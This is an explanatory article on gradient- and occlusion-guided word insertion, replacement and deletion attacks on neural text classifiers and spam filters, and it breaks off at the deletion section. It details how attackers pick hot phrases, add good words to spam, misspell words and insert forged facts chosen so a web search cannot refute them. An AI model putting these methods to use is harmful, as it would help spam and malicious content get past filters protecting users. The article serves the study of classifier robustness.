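# Gradient-guided word insertion, replacement and deletion attacks on text classifiers, and the human editing they need

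## Text classifiers, loss gradients and why small changes to text are visible

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam, or praise and complaints in customer reviews. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the parameters) come from training on texts that people have labelled. In text classification, an *adversarial example* is a text that an attacker has edited so that the classifier mislabels it but people still give it the original label.

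One family of attacks makes adversarial examples by using a classifier's loss gradients to choose a few words to insert, replace or delete. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) set out the first full version. The method's calculations identify promising words and positions, and a person then writes the edits so that the text still reads like ordinary prose. Attacks on image classifiers don't need this human editing, but applying the same mathematics unchanged to text produces gibberish because of how classifiers represent text as numbers.

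### From text to numbers: the two target classifiers

Liang and colleagues attacked two networks that other researchers had designed, one that works on characters and one that works on words.

The character-level network comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). Its alphabet has 70 characters: 26 letters, ten digits, 33 other characters and the line break. Each of these characters becomes a *one-hot vector*, a list of 70 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in that character's place, so "c" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, ..., 0). Spaces and characters outside the alphabet become 70 zeros. The network accepts 1,014 characters and ignores the rest, so the input is a grid of about 71,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Six convolutional layers slide small filters along this grid and record how strongly each stretch of text matches each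 filter. Three further layers combine the matches into one score per category.

One of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used to train this design was the DBpedia ontology dataset, which holds the titles and abstracts of Wikipedia articles in 14 classes such as Company, Building and Film. They drew 40,000 training texts and 5,000 test texts from each class, or 560,000 and 70,000 in all. This first target is very accurate on ordinary text. Different versions of the network mislabelled between 1.55% and 1.98% of the test texts, though a much simpler method that counts short word sequences did slightly better, at 1.31%.

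Kim (2014) designed the word-level network in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*. The network turns each word into an *embedding*, a vector of 300 numbers looked up in a table. Kim took the table from word2vec, a model that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words of similar meaning usually lie close together in this table, but in Kim's list of neighbours the word closest to "bad" is "good", presumably because the two fit the same grammatical slots. When Kim allowed training on film reviews to adjust the vectors, the closest word became "terrible".

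Kim's network has a single convolutional layer, with 100 filters for each span of three, four or five neighbouring words. For each filter, the network keeps only the highest value anywhere in the sentence, so one phrase can determine the filter's output regardless of the rest of the sentence. A final layer turns these outputs into a probability for each class.

The datasets for this second target are small. MR has 10,662 one-sentence film reviews and CR has 3,775 customer reviews of products such as cameras and music players, all labelled positive or negative. With the word2vec vectors, Kim's network labelled about 81% of MR and 84 to 85% of CR correctly. The third dataset, MPQA, has 10,606 entries averaging three words, and the network's accuracy on it was between 89% and 90%. Kim calls the MPQA task opinion polarity detection, while Liang and colleagues give the labels as objective and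 subjective. Both papers give exactly the same size for the dataset, so one of the descriptions is probably a mistake.

### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given text. That measure is the *loss*, which Liang and colleagues write as J(F, x, c), where F is the network, x the numbers that encode the text and c the correct class. A common choice, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, also use, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

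J(F, x, c) = −log p(c | x)

If the network gives a positive film review a 99% probability of being positive, the loss is 0.01. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6, so an attacker tries to raise it.

The *gradient* of the loss is a list of rates of change. During training, the program computes how the loss responds to each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss responds to each number in the *input*. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that backpropagation, the algorithm used for training, also delivers this second gradient, so the attacker can get it with little computation. It has one entry per input number. A large positive entry means that raising the number a little would raise the loss a lot, a large negative entry means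 that lowering it a little would do so, and an entry near zero means that a small change to the number would hardly affect the loss.

For text, the classifier's output is most sensitive to the characters or words with the largest gradient entries, and Liang and colleagues base their search for "hot phrases" on this. But a gradient is exact only for vanishingly small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change. The gradient can suggest where an edit might change the classification, but the attacker still has to run the classifier on the edited text to find out.

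### The fast gradient sign method on images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the input gradient into a one-line attack on image classifiers, the *fast gradient sign method*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(F, x, c))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Every number in the image therefore changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the paper's best-known demonstration, one step with ε = 0.007 is enough to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. That change is about the smallest that an 8-bit image file can record, and nobody can see it.

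Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the attack shifts the total by ε·m·n. ε stays tiny, but n grows with the image. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 (figures chosen only for illustration) and ε = 0.007, the total moves by 10.5, which could easily change the classification. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. Their results fit this argument. A simple classifier mislabelled 99.9% of altered images of handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

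All of this works because a pixel value is a brightness, and changing it slightly gives another valid brightness. The attacked image is therefore a proper image, which the attacker can save, send and show to people.

### The same method on text

The character-level network's input has about 71,000 numbers, so many small shifts could add up there too, but the shifted numbers no longer encode text. Shifting each entry of a one-hot vector by 0.007 gives 70 numbers, one near 1 and the rest near 0, that correspond to no character. To get text back, the attacker has to round each vector to the nearest real character. This either restores the original letter, which undoes the attack, or produces a different letter, which the reader can see.

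Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the perturbation to word embeddings instead of one-hot vectors, because embeddings can be changed by small amounts in any direction. The changed vectors, however, rarely correspond to words. Kim counted 18,765 different words in the MR film reviews, which is so few for a space of 300 dimensions that a vector moved slightly away from "good" almost never matches any word. Miyato and colleagues therefore used the shifted vectors only during training, to make the classifier steadier, and said they no longer intended the method as a defence against an attacker.

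Liang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to a character-level network and converted the altered input back into text. The network correctly labels the DBpedia entry "The Suzuki DR-Z400 is a dual purpose motorcycle manufactured by Suzuki." as Means of Transportation. The attack changes the label to Company, but the text now begins "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle" and continues in the same way. The original letters are unchanged, but the spaces have become letters. This is probably because the encoding gives each letter a vector containing a 1, which a small shift cannot overtake, while a space is all zeros, so even the slightest increase makes some letter the best match.

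To make the changes less visible, Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the characters with the largest gradients. The description of the motorcycle then read "is afdual purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea by Suzuki". A patient reader can work out the meaning, but any reader would notice that the text had been altered.

A standard workaround for the rounding problem at the word level is to replace each shifted vector with the nearest real word. Gong and colleagues did this in 2018, and three of the six benchmark methods in *Elephant in the Room* (2020) are attacks of this kind. The output consists of dictionary words but seldom forms sentences. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) attributes this to shifting and replacing every word, important or not, and calls the results "word-salad outputs". Liang and colleagues add that the method depends heavily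 on the quality of the embeddings. Judging by Kim's neighbours, for example, a program that rounds a shifted "bad" to the nearest other word may well write "good", which keeps the sentence fluent but reverses its meaning.

Sato and colleagues allowed a word's vector to move only towards existing words, in practice its ten or so nearest neighbours. This makes the perturbation much easier to interpret, because each shift can be read as one word moving towards another. But a small shift still ends somewhere between the two words, and producing text requires moving all the way to the second. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024), an encoder turns the text into a vector, the fast gradient sign method shifts that vector, and a trained decoder writes a new text from the result. The formula limits how far the vector moves, but even a small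 shift may change the meaning a lot.

### What an attack on text has to achieve

Liang and colleagues set three requirements for an attack. The edited text must fool the classifier, the edits must not draw human readers' attention, and the text must remain useful, meaning that it keeps its meaning and people can still classify it correctly without much effort. They give the example of spam, which is useless to the spammer if it gets past the filter but no longer delivers the advertisement.

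The second and third requirements are about people, and it helps to have separate names for what they ask. An edited text has *validity* if people give it the same label as the original. It has *naturalness* if people take it for ordinary human writing. The damaged Suzuki sentence is valid, since anyone can tell that it concerns a motorcycle, and it is not natural at all. A film review in which "good" has become "bad" is perfectly natural and no longer valid, because the classifier that changes its verdict on it is simply right. (Liang and colleagues also kept the two apart when they tested their texts on students, who first labelled each text and then marked any place that looked tampered with.)

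In the spam example, a correct label is not enough. The edited text also needs *semantic consistency*, which means it still says what the original said, as far as the reader's purpose requires. If an edit removes the shop's name from an advertisement, everyone would still call the message spam, so it is valid, but the spammer gains nothing by sending it. How strict this condition is depends on the use. A spammer can tolerate an irrelevant extra sentence that would ruin an encyclopedia entry.

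What an attacker can compute depends on their access to the classifier. In a *white-box* attack, as Xu and colleagues define it, the attacker has the network's architecture, parameters and gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Xu and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical because companies rarely publish their parameters. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker uses full access to the classifier to train a text generator and then needs no further access. The fast gradient sign method is a white-box attack because it needs the network's gradients. Even with full access, an attacker can't directly change the embeddings in a classifier running on someone else's server. They can change embeddings in a private copy, but the real spam filter receives only a string of characters and looks up the embeddings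 itself.

Liang and colleagues attacked both networks in both settings. For the black-box version, instead of using the gradient, they blanked out one word at a time and recorded how the network's confidence changed. This version assumes that the classifier reports its confidence and that the attacker has the training texts, so it is not fully black-box.

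## Finding the words to edit from gradients and frequency

To make a classifier label a company's description as Building, an attacker has to know which words push a text towards that class and where in the description to make changes. Liang and colleagues use input gradients to find both. They search the whole training set once to list useful words for each class, then search the text under attack to list places to edit.

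### From hot characters to hot phrases

For the character-level network, the search of the training set goes like this:

1. Run backpropagation on every training text with its correct label. Each character position gets 70 gradient entries, one for each character in the alphabet.
2. Rank the characters in the text by their largest entry, ignoring its sign, and keep the top 50. These are the *hot characters*.
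3. Call a word *hot* if it contains at least three hot characters.
4. Join neighbouring hot words into a *hot phrase*. A hot word without a hot neighbour counts as a hot phrase by itself.
5. Pool the hot phrases of all the texts in a class, count them, and keep the most frequent.

The phrases that remain are the class's *hot training phrases*. Liang and colleagues chose 50 characters by trial and error. For the word-level network, they skip the character step and pick the words whose vectors have the largest gradient entries.

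The top ten for the Building class are "historic" (7,279 occurrences), "building" (4,954), "church" (3,978), "Register" (3,418), "located" (2,604), "house" (2,447), "built" (1,927), "is a" (1,761), "museum" (1,239) and "is" (1,101). "Register" presumably comes from the National Register of Historic Places, which lists many American buildings.

These numbers count only the occurrences with a high gradient. The word "is" must appear in most of the 40,000 Building texts, since encyclopedia entries usually open with "X is a ...", yet it was hot only 1,101 times. "Historic" is a much rarer word, but it was hot 7,279 times. An ordinary word count would have ranked "the" and "is" highest, which would not have helped the attacker find words associated with buildings.

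The list oddly includes "is" and "is a", which don't distinguish a building from a film. Under the three-character rule, a two-letter word also can't be hot. Perhaps the program counted the spaces around a word as part of it, but Liang and colleagues don't explain. Anyone who uses the list has to know to skip these entries.

Counting hot phrases across many texts makes the list more dependable than any single gradient. A word's effect on the classifier depends on the words around it, so a phrase that is hot in one text may have little effect in another. A phrase that was hot in thousands of texts will probably affect the classifier in a new one too.

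Liang and colleagues compute the gradient again for the text under attack and use it to pick out the *hot sample phrases*, with no counting. In an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange, one of these is "principal stock exchange of Uganda. It was founded", and inserting the single word "historic" just before it changes the label from Company to Building. The attacker takes the words to insert from the hot training phrases of the *target* class and uses the hot sample phrases to decide where to insert, replace or delete. Each class has its own list of hot training phrases, so the attacker can choose which wrong label to aim for.

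### Influence without direction

Both searches use the size of the gradient and ignore its sign. A small example shows what this leaves out.

Suppose a classifier of film reviews is given the text "the dull plot", and each word has a vector of two numbers. As in Kim's network, each filter keeps only its highest value in the text. One filter takes the first number of each vector, and its highest value is 0.9, from "dull". The other takes the second number, and its highest value is 0.5, from "plot". The output layer multiplies these values by 2 and −1 and adds the results, so the score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this into a probability of 0.786 that the review is negative, so the classifier correctly labels it negative.

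The loss is −log 0.786, or 0.241. When the score rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − 0.786 = 0.214. Multiplying by the output weights gives the gradient for each word:

| Word | Vector | Gradient of the loss | Size | P(negative) after deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.786 |
| dull | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.428, 0) | 0.428 | 0.525 |
| plot | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.214) | 0.214 | 0.832 |

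The sizes correctly show that "dull" is the most influential word and "the" is irrelevant. Deleting "dull" almost changes the label. But "plot" ranks second, and deleting it raises the classifier's confidence in the correct label. An attacker who worked down the list would therefore undo part of the attack with the second edit.

Every gradient in this example contains the factor 0.214, which is one minus the probability of the correct label. If the classifier were 99.9% sure of that label, the factor would be 0.001 and the gradients would all be tiny, but their order would stay the same. This is a good reason to take the top 50 characters of each text, as Liang and colleagues do, instead of every character above a fixed threshold.

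To predict what an edit will do, the attacker needs the direction of the gradient and the direction of the edit. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks that edit individual words or characters, gives the usual estimate:

change in loss ≈ ∇ₓJ · (x′ − x)

Here x′ − x is the difference between the edited and the original input, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If deleting a word means moving its vector to zero, the estimate for "dull" is (−0.428) × (−0.9), or about +0.39. The true change is +0.40. For "plot" the estimate is −0.11 and the true change is −0.06, so the sign is right but the size is almost double. The estimate is off because, with "plot" gone, the second filter picks up the 0.2 in "dull" instead of falling to zero.

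The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* says such estimates assume that the loss is close to linear near the input and that the rest of the text stays fixed. Both assumptions are probably false in most cases, but the attacks usually succeed anyway. The survey also calls ranking by size alone a sound but imprecise heuristic. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) instead use the signed estimate, which lets them compare specific replacements before trying any.

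The missing sign also affects the lists that Liang and colleagues publish. In the CR product reviews, "not" is the top hot training phrase of the negative class, as expected, but it also ranks seventh in the positive class. Presumably it has a large gradient in positive reviews because it pulls them towards the negative label. Inserting it to make a complaint look like praise would be a mistake, but an attacker couldn't tell this from the ranking. Liang and colleagues suggest layer-wise relevance propagation as a possible refinement, which separates the words that support a classification from those that count against it.

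The network also affects how useful the ranking is. In the example, a word gets a gradient only if it supplies a filter's highest value, so the gradients single out a few words. If a classifier instead averages the word vectors and applies the same output weights, moving any word's vector by a given amount changes the average equally, so every position has the same gradient. The gradients would rank "dull" and "the" equally, even though "dull" would contribute sixteen times as much to the score (1.6 against 0.1, before dividing by three).

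### Blanking out one word at a time

An attacker who can't compute gradients can measure each word's effect directly, by hiding the word and running the classifier again. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), which uses this technique to explain the output of commercial classifiers, defines the importance of word i in text x as

Imp(wᵢ; x) = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x₋ᵢ)

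where ŷ is the label that the classifier gave to the full text and x₋ᵢ is the text without the word. The usual name is *occlusion*, or leave-one-out.

Liang and colleagues replace each word in turn with the same number of spaces as it has letters. In one example, the character-level network assigns a 70-word entry on the British television series *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* to Film with 95.5% confidence. They classify 70 copies of the entry, each with a different word blanked out. Without "television" the confidence falls by 42.2 points, to 53.3%, and without "British" it falls by 26.9 points, to 68.6%. These two words become the hot sample phrases. Blanking out the first "Edward" raises the confidence to 98.2%, so occlusion shows whether a word raises or lowers the confidence, which the size of a gradient does not. In the "dull plot" example, occlusion would have given 0.261 for "dull" and −0.046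 for "plot".

The spaces keep every other character in its place, which matters because the network is sensitive to the layout of the text. When Liang and colleagues remove "British" and close the gap, the confidence drops by 35.0 points instead of 26.9. Other attacks delete the word, set its vector to zero, or replace it with a special symbol for an unknown or masked word, according to the *Token-Modification* survey. All of these methods measure the effect of removing a word, so the attacker still has to test how the classifier reacts to a different word in the same place.

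To find hot training phrases by occlusion, Liang and colleagues repeat the procedure on every training text, keep the one word per text whose removal changes the result most, and count those words by class. The resulting lists closely resemble those from gradients. For the CR reviews, seven of the top ten positive words appear in both lists ("great", "easy", "good", "excellent", "best", "nice" and "love"), as do eight of the top ten negative words. Across all their experiments, about 80% of the hot training phrases match, and the hot sample phrases for a given text are often identical.

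Each method also finds usable words that the other misses. Only the gradients found "disappointed" and "terrible" in CR, while only occlusion found "beautiful" and "charming" in the MR film reviews. Liang and colleagues believe that the black-box attack is as effective as the white-box one. The overlap makes this plausible, but they did not compare the two attacks' success rates on the same texts.

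Searching the DBpedia training set on a desktop computer took 116 hours with gradients and 107 hours with occlusion, or about eight hours per class. The three smaller datasets took minutes. DBpedia has 560,000 training texts, so both methods took roughly 0.7 seconds per text. This is surprising because gradients need only one forward and one backward pass per text, however long it is, while occlusion needs a forward pass for every word. The similar times probably have more to do with how Liang and colleagues programmed the two searches than with the methods themselves. The attacker needs to run the search only once for each classifier and can then use the resulting lists on any number of texts.

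Occlusion still requires the training texts and the classifier's confidence scores. With labels alone, the *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* test would have shown almost nothing, because the network still gives Film more than half of the probability without "television", so the label would not have changed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge both requirements and suggest avoiding them by training a substitute classifier and fooling that one, in the hope that the same text also fools the target.

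### Good words and spam filters

Attackers of spam filters chose words to insert by their frequency in one class of text long before neural text classifiers. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies spammers who add words typical of legitimate email to their messages. Liang and colleagues don't cite this work, but Ebrahimi and colleagues trace attacks on neural networks back to attacks on such filters.

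Lowd and Meek trained two common types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both types are linear: each word has a fixed weight, and the filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and compares the total with a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter the weight is

log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

which is negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. This weight is also the gradient of the filter's score with respect to the word's presence. It is the same in every message and at every position, so a single list of good words works everywhere and the spammer can add them all at the end. With a neural network the effect of a word depends on its surroundings, which is why Liang and colleagues need gradients from many texts and a separate search for the place to edit.

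Lowd and Meek first tried word lists that a spammer could compile without access to the filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding random words. The most frequent words in ordinary English worked better, but still not well. The most effective list ranked words by the ratio of their frequency in ordinary English to their frequency in spam. Lowd and Meek then let the attacker send test messages to the filter. The table shows how many added words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

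| How the attacker chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent words in one of four collections of English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Highest frequency ratio, best collection for each filter | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found with test messages | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Best good words found with test messages | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

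The first two rows differ for the same reason that "is" and "historic" do in their effect on a classifier. A word that is common everywhere carries little weight in the classification, so an attacker has to find words that are both common in one class and important to the classifier. The ratio finds them by comparing classes, while Liang and colleagues count only high-gradient occurrences. The ratio's effectiveness also depends on the comparison texts. Reuters news articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, for which Usenet messages worked best.

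Later accounts of these results seem to contradict one another because they refer to different word lists. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that random and common words were ineffective against naive Bayes, a finding about the dictionary and frequent-word lists. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes naive Bayes as extremely vulnerable even to spammers with no access to the filter, which fits only the ratio list. The filter's design also matters. In a 2004 experiment by Wittel and Wu, described in the 2016 review, common words badly damaged the SpamBayes filter but hardly affected CRM114.

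The attacks in the last two rows of the table use only the filter's verdict, spam or not spam. The attacker turns a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the verdict changes. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the version that the filter only just blocks. Any word that gets it through is a good word. To find the strongest good words, the attacker adds a spammy word to the message and checks which of them still get it through. This takes many more tests, but unlike occlusion, it doesn't need confidence scores. It works because the word weights in a linear filter add up, so a word that helps one message get through helps them all, which isn't guaranteed with a neural network.

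On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it gave a few words very large weights, so nine well-chosen words were enough to get spam past it.

Spammers seldom have a filter's training data. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that later researchers often used the most frequent words in legitimate messages as a stand-in for good words. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes an attack on a naive Bayes filter in which even one added word significantly reduced accuracy. Lowd and Meek also saw that a list of unrelated words would be easy to detect. They suggested searching the internet for paragraphs with many good words, or having a language model write sentences containing them.

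### How well gradients rank words

Several later studies tested whether words with large gradients are the best ones to edit. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) tests this most directly. Its attack ranks the words of a text, then replaces them in that order until the predicted label changes, each time choosing the permitted substitute that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. The study varies only how the words are ranked, which is by gradient size, by occlusion or at random.

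They attacked two kinds of network, BERT (a pretrained language model adapted for classification) and an LSTM (an older design that reads a text word by word). The texts were film reviews from MR, business reviews from Yelp, and sentence pairs from SNLI, where the classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. These are the attack success rates, meaning the percentage of attacked texts whose predicted label changed, with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings:

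| Classifier and texts | Random order | Gradient | Occlusion (unknown-word symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 72.3 | 77.6 | 92.3 |
| BERT, MR | 48.8 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| BERT, SNLI | 82.6 | 68.4 | 85.1 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 88.3 | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| LSTM, MR | 68.0 | 76.6 | 81.0 |

Yoo and colleagues repeated this with two other sources of substitutes, for 15 comparisons in all. Occlusion did at least as well as the gradient in 12 of them. The gradient also beat random order in 12, but its median gain over all 15 was only one percentage point, and on SNLI with HowNet it did 14 points worse than random order. They don't explain that result, but it is compatible with the "dull plot" example, in which a word that the attacker should have left alone had a large gradient.

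The gradient's clear advantage is speed. Occlusion queries the classifier once for every word before the first edit, while the gradient method ranks all the words with a single backward pass. In attacks on BERT using the long Yelp reviews, with substitutes taken from neighbouring word vectors, both methods had a success rate of 33.2%, but the gradient attack needed 55 queries per successful example and occlusion needed 187.

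The small gains over random order may be due more to the benchmark than to the rankings. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) counted the substitutes from neighbouring word vectors that this benchmark's rules permit. The average word has 0.72, and words with at least one average only 2.63. With so few choices, the attack soon tries them all, and the order hardly matters. On film reviews, random order succeeded 16.8% of the time and occlusion 17.8%. When Berger and colleagues dropped the rules, both succeeded 99.6% of the time, so success rates didn't distinguish them there either.

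A good ranking did reduce the number of edits in the unrestricted test. The replacement rate, the share of a text's words that the attack changes, was 20.2% with random order and 16.6% with occlusion. This rate may matter more than the success rate to someone who has to make each edit look natural by hand. But Berger and colleagues did not include gradients in the comparison, and neither their benchmark nor that of Yoo and colleagues tests insertion. The two benchmarks provide evidence about how well an attacker can choose where to edit, but almost none about the value of counting hot phrases across a training set.

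More recent results are more favorable to gradients but less direct. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) presents a detector that looks for edited words in attacked texts. Gradients ranked the edited words higher than did methods based on attention, the weights that a language model assigns to different words as it processes a text. But those edits had already fooled the classifier, so the edited words were bound to be influential. Finding them afterwards is easier than predicting which words in an unedited text could be changed to fool the classifier.

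*WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests against five attacks. The only attack that ranks words by gradient had the highest success rate on both datasets, and the paper suggests that the ranking may be why. But the attacks also differ in how they choose replacement words, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the replacements.

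## The three edits and the human work in each

The two searches supply hot phrases and places to edit, but a person still has to turn these into a text that won't make readers suspicious. Liang and colleagues insert new material, replace existing words, or delete words (they call replacement "modification" and deletion "removal"). A program can do nearly all the work of choosing a misspelling, but very little of the work of writing an extra sentence.

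### Inserting a word

The smallest insertion is a single word, such as "historic" before "principal stock exchange" in the Uganda Securities Exchange entry. Adding it changes the character-level network's prediction from Company, with 99.7% confidence, to Building, with 88.6%. The word's position also matters. In the first version of their paper, Liang and colleagues also tried inserting "historic" later in the entry, before "exchange had just one listing", and the label stayed Company with 99.6% confidence.

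Both the word and the position come from the gradient searches, so the person has only a small part here. "Historic" is the only adjective among the top ten hot training phrases for buildings, and hardly anything but an adjective fits between "the" and "principal". A program working down the list would also produce "the church principal stock exchange". The person then has to decide whether the new claim is believable. Calling the exchange historic is a stretch, since it dates from 1997 and opened with a single listing, but most readers would probably pass over the word as padding.

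### Inserting a fact

Inserting one word is often not enough, and inserting several hot phrases separately would spoil the text, so Liang and colleagues combine them in one clause or sentence. They borrow ways of doing this unobtrusively from *natural-language watermarking*, which hides a mark in a text by changing its wording so that the owner can later recognise copies.

*Natural Language Watermarking*, a 2005 survey by Topkara, Taskiran and Delp, gives a simple example. A sentence can call Midshire a wonderful, decent, fine, great or nice little city or town. These options make ten versions of the sentence, so the choice of version can encode one digit ("fine" with "town" stands for 5). Other techniques change the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive, or add information about something the text has already named. In a news story about the chess player Bobby Fischer,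 "He is being detained in Japan" becomes "He, an American citizen, is being detained in Japan". The added information can come from elsewhere in the story or from a database of facts.

Liang and colleagues extend two such techniques. One inserts semantically empty phrases. The other inserts presuppositions, which Vybornova and Macq (2007), in *A method of text watermarking using presuppositions*, define as information that readers already know or should treat as known. Vybornova and Macq say that adding or removing a presupposition preserves the meaning only if all the relations between the people and things in the text stay the same.

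The entry on *Hot Issue*, a record by the South Korean band Big Bang, shows how insertion works. The network originally assigned the entry to the Album class with 99.9% confidence. The entry mentions the band's label, YG Entertainment, so Liang and colleagues searched the web for that name together with various hot training phrases of the Company class. Within a few tries they found a suitable fact on Wikipedia, and they added "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea" after the label's name. The network then assigned the entry to Company with 94.0% confidence.

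In this example the program supplied "company", "founded" and "entertainment". A person chose the search terms, read the results, picked a fact that belonged there and wrote the clause. A person also seems to have chosen the position, because Liang and colleagues justify it by the company name in the entry, not by a gradient. They mention databases of facts as an alternative to web search. Using one would make the lookup easier to automate, but not the writing.

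Watermarking could not have supplied the missing program. According to Topkara and colleagues, no watermarking system had yet got beyond a proof of concept, and they knew of no fully implemented parser for meaning. They also warned that even a small local change can alter a sentence's meaning or make it ungrammatical. A watermarker also has an easier task than an attacker, since any of the ten Midshire sentences will do as long as the owner can decode it. An attacker needs particular words near a particular place, and nothing in the Uganda entry has "historic" as a synonym. The first version of Liang and colleagues' paper already contains all three edits and doesn't mention watermarking, so watermarking probably gave them a justification and some refinements more than a method.

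When no true fact connects the text to the target class, Liang and colleagues insert an invented statement, which they call a *forged fact*. To make the classifier label the entry for the APM 20 Lionceau, a French two-seat aircraft, as Film, they add the sentence "Lionceau has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe." The label changes from Means of Transportation, at 99.9%, to Film, at 90.2%. A forged fact should rework real things, here a director and an aircraft, so that people believe it. Liang and colleagues discard any forgery that a web search can refute.

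The program supplies four hot phrases ("romantic", "movie", "directed by" and "American"), and everything else is human work. Someone has to invent a story linking an aircraft to a film, write it in the style of the entry, and search for evidence against it. The search is easier to pass than it sounds, because few sources record which films a given light aircraft did not appear in. The story apparently took more than one attempt. In the first version of the paper, the aircraft appears in an action movie directed by Ron Howard, and the network's confidence in Film is only 82.4%.

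### Replacing words and letters

Replacement is the closest of the three edits to being automatic. For the character-level network, Liang and colleagues use common misspellings from a published collection and swaps between characters that look alike, such as the digit 1 for a lower-case l. A program can generate these candidates for every hot sample phrase and use the gradients to check whether each should raise the loss for the original class and lower it for the target class.

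Their example is an entry on the 1939 comedy *Maisie*, with "comedy film property" as its hot sample phrase. The misspelling "flim" swaps two letters. In the one-hot encoding this changes four numbers, two for each letter position. Multiplying each change (+1 or −1) by the matching gradient gives the estimated effect on the two losses:

| Change in the input | Gradient of the loss for Film | Estimated effect | Gradient of the loss for Company | Estimated effect |
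|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd letter: "i" from 1 to 0 | −0.019 | +0.019 | 4.615 | −4.615 |
| 2nd letter: "l" from 0 to 1 | 0.007 | +0.007 | −1.717 | −1.717 |
| 3rd letter: "i" from 0 to 1 | 0.015 | +0.015 | −3.505 | −3.505 |
| 3rd letter: "l" from 1 to 0 | −0.032 | +0.032 | 7.622 | −7.622 |
| Total | | +0.073 | | −17.5 |

All eight signs favour the attack. Liang and colleagues report that it changes the label from Film, at 99.6%, to Company, at 99.0%, even though the text still contains "films" and, in the title at its end, "(film)".

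The estimated sizes, however, are far off. A fall from 99.6% to at most 1% raises the loss for Film from 0.004 to at least 4.6, more than sixty times the estimated increase. For Company, the estimated change is too large. In every row the Company gradient is about −240 times the Film gradient, as expected if Film has 99.6% of the probability and Company has nearly all of the remaining 0.4%. The loss for Company therefore starts at about 5.5 and cannot fall by the estimated 17.5, because a loss is never negative. The constant ratio also means that the two gradient checks were equivalent here, since whatever lowered the probability of Film had to raise that of Company. They would differ if the remaining probability were spread over several classes.

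A program can still use the gradients to sort good misspellings from bad ones, and it can run the final test on the classifier. The person only has to judge how many typos a reader will forgive. Liang and colleagues complain that an attack by Gao and colleagues, which edits only characters, can harm a text with too many typos. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) excludes misspellings from its attack because a spell check ahead of the classifier can easily remove them.

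For the word-level network, Liang and colleagues replace by paraphrase, which again requires a person. In a favourable review of a music player, the reviewer says that browsing by composer is handy when the composer is "different from" the artist. They change "different from" to "not", the top hot training phrase for negative product reviews, and the label goes from Positive, at 83.9%, to Negative, at 92.0%. The program supplied "not", but a person had to notice that it could replace "different from" in this sentence. A dictionary of synonyms would be unlikely to offer that replacement, because the two are interchangeable only in certain sentences.

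### Deleting words

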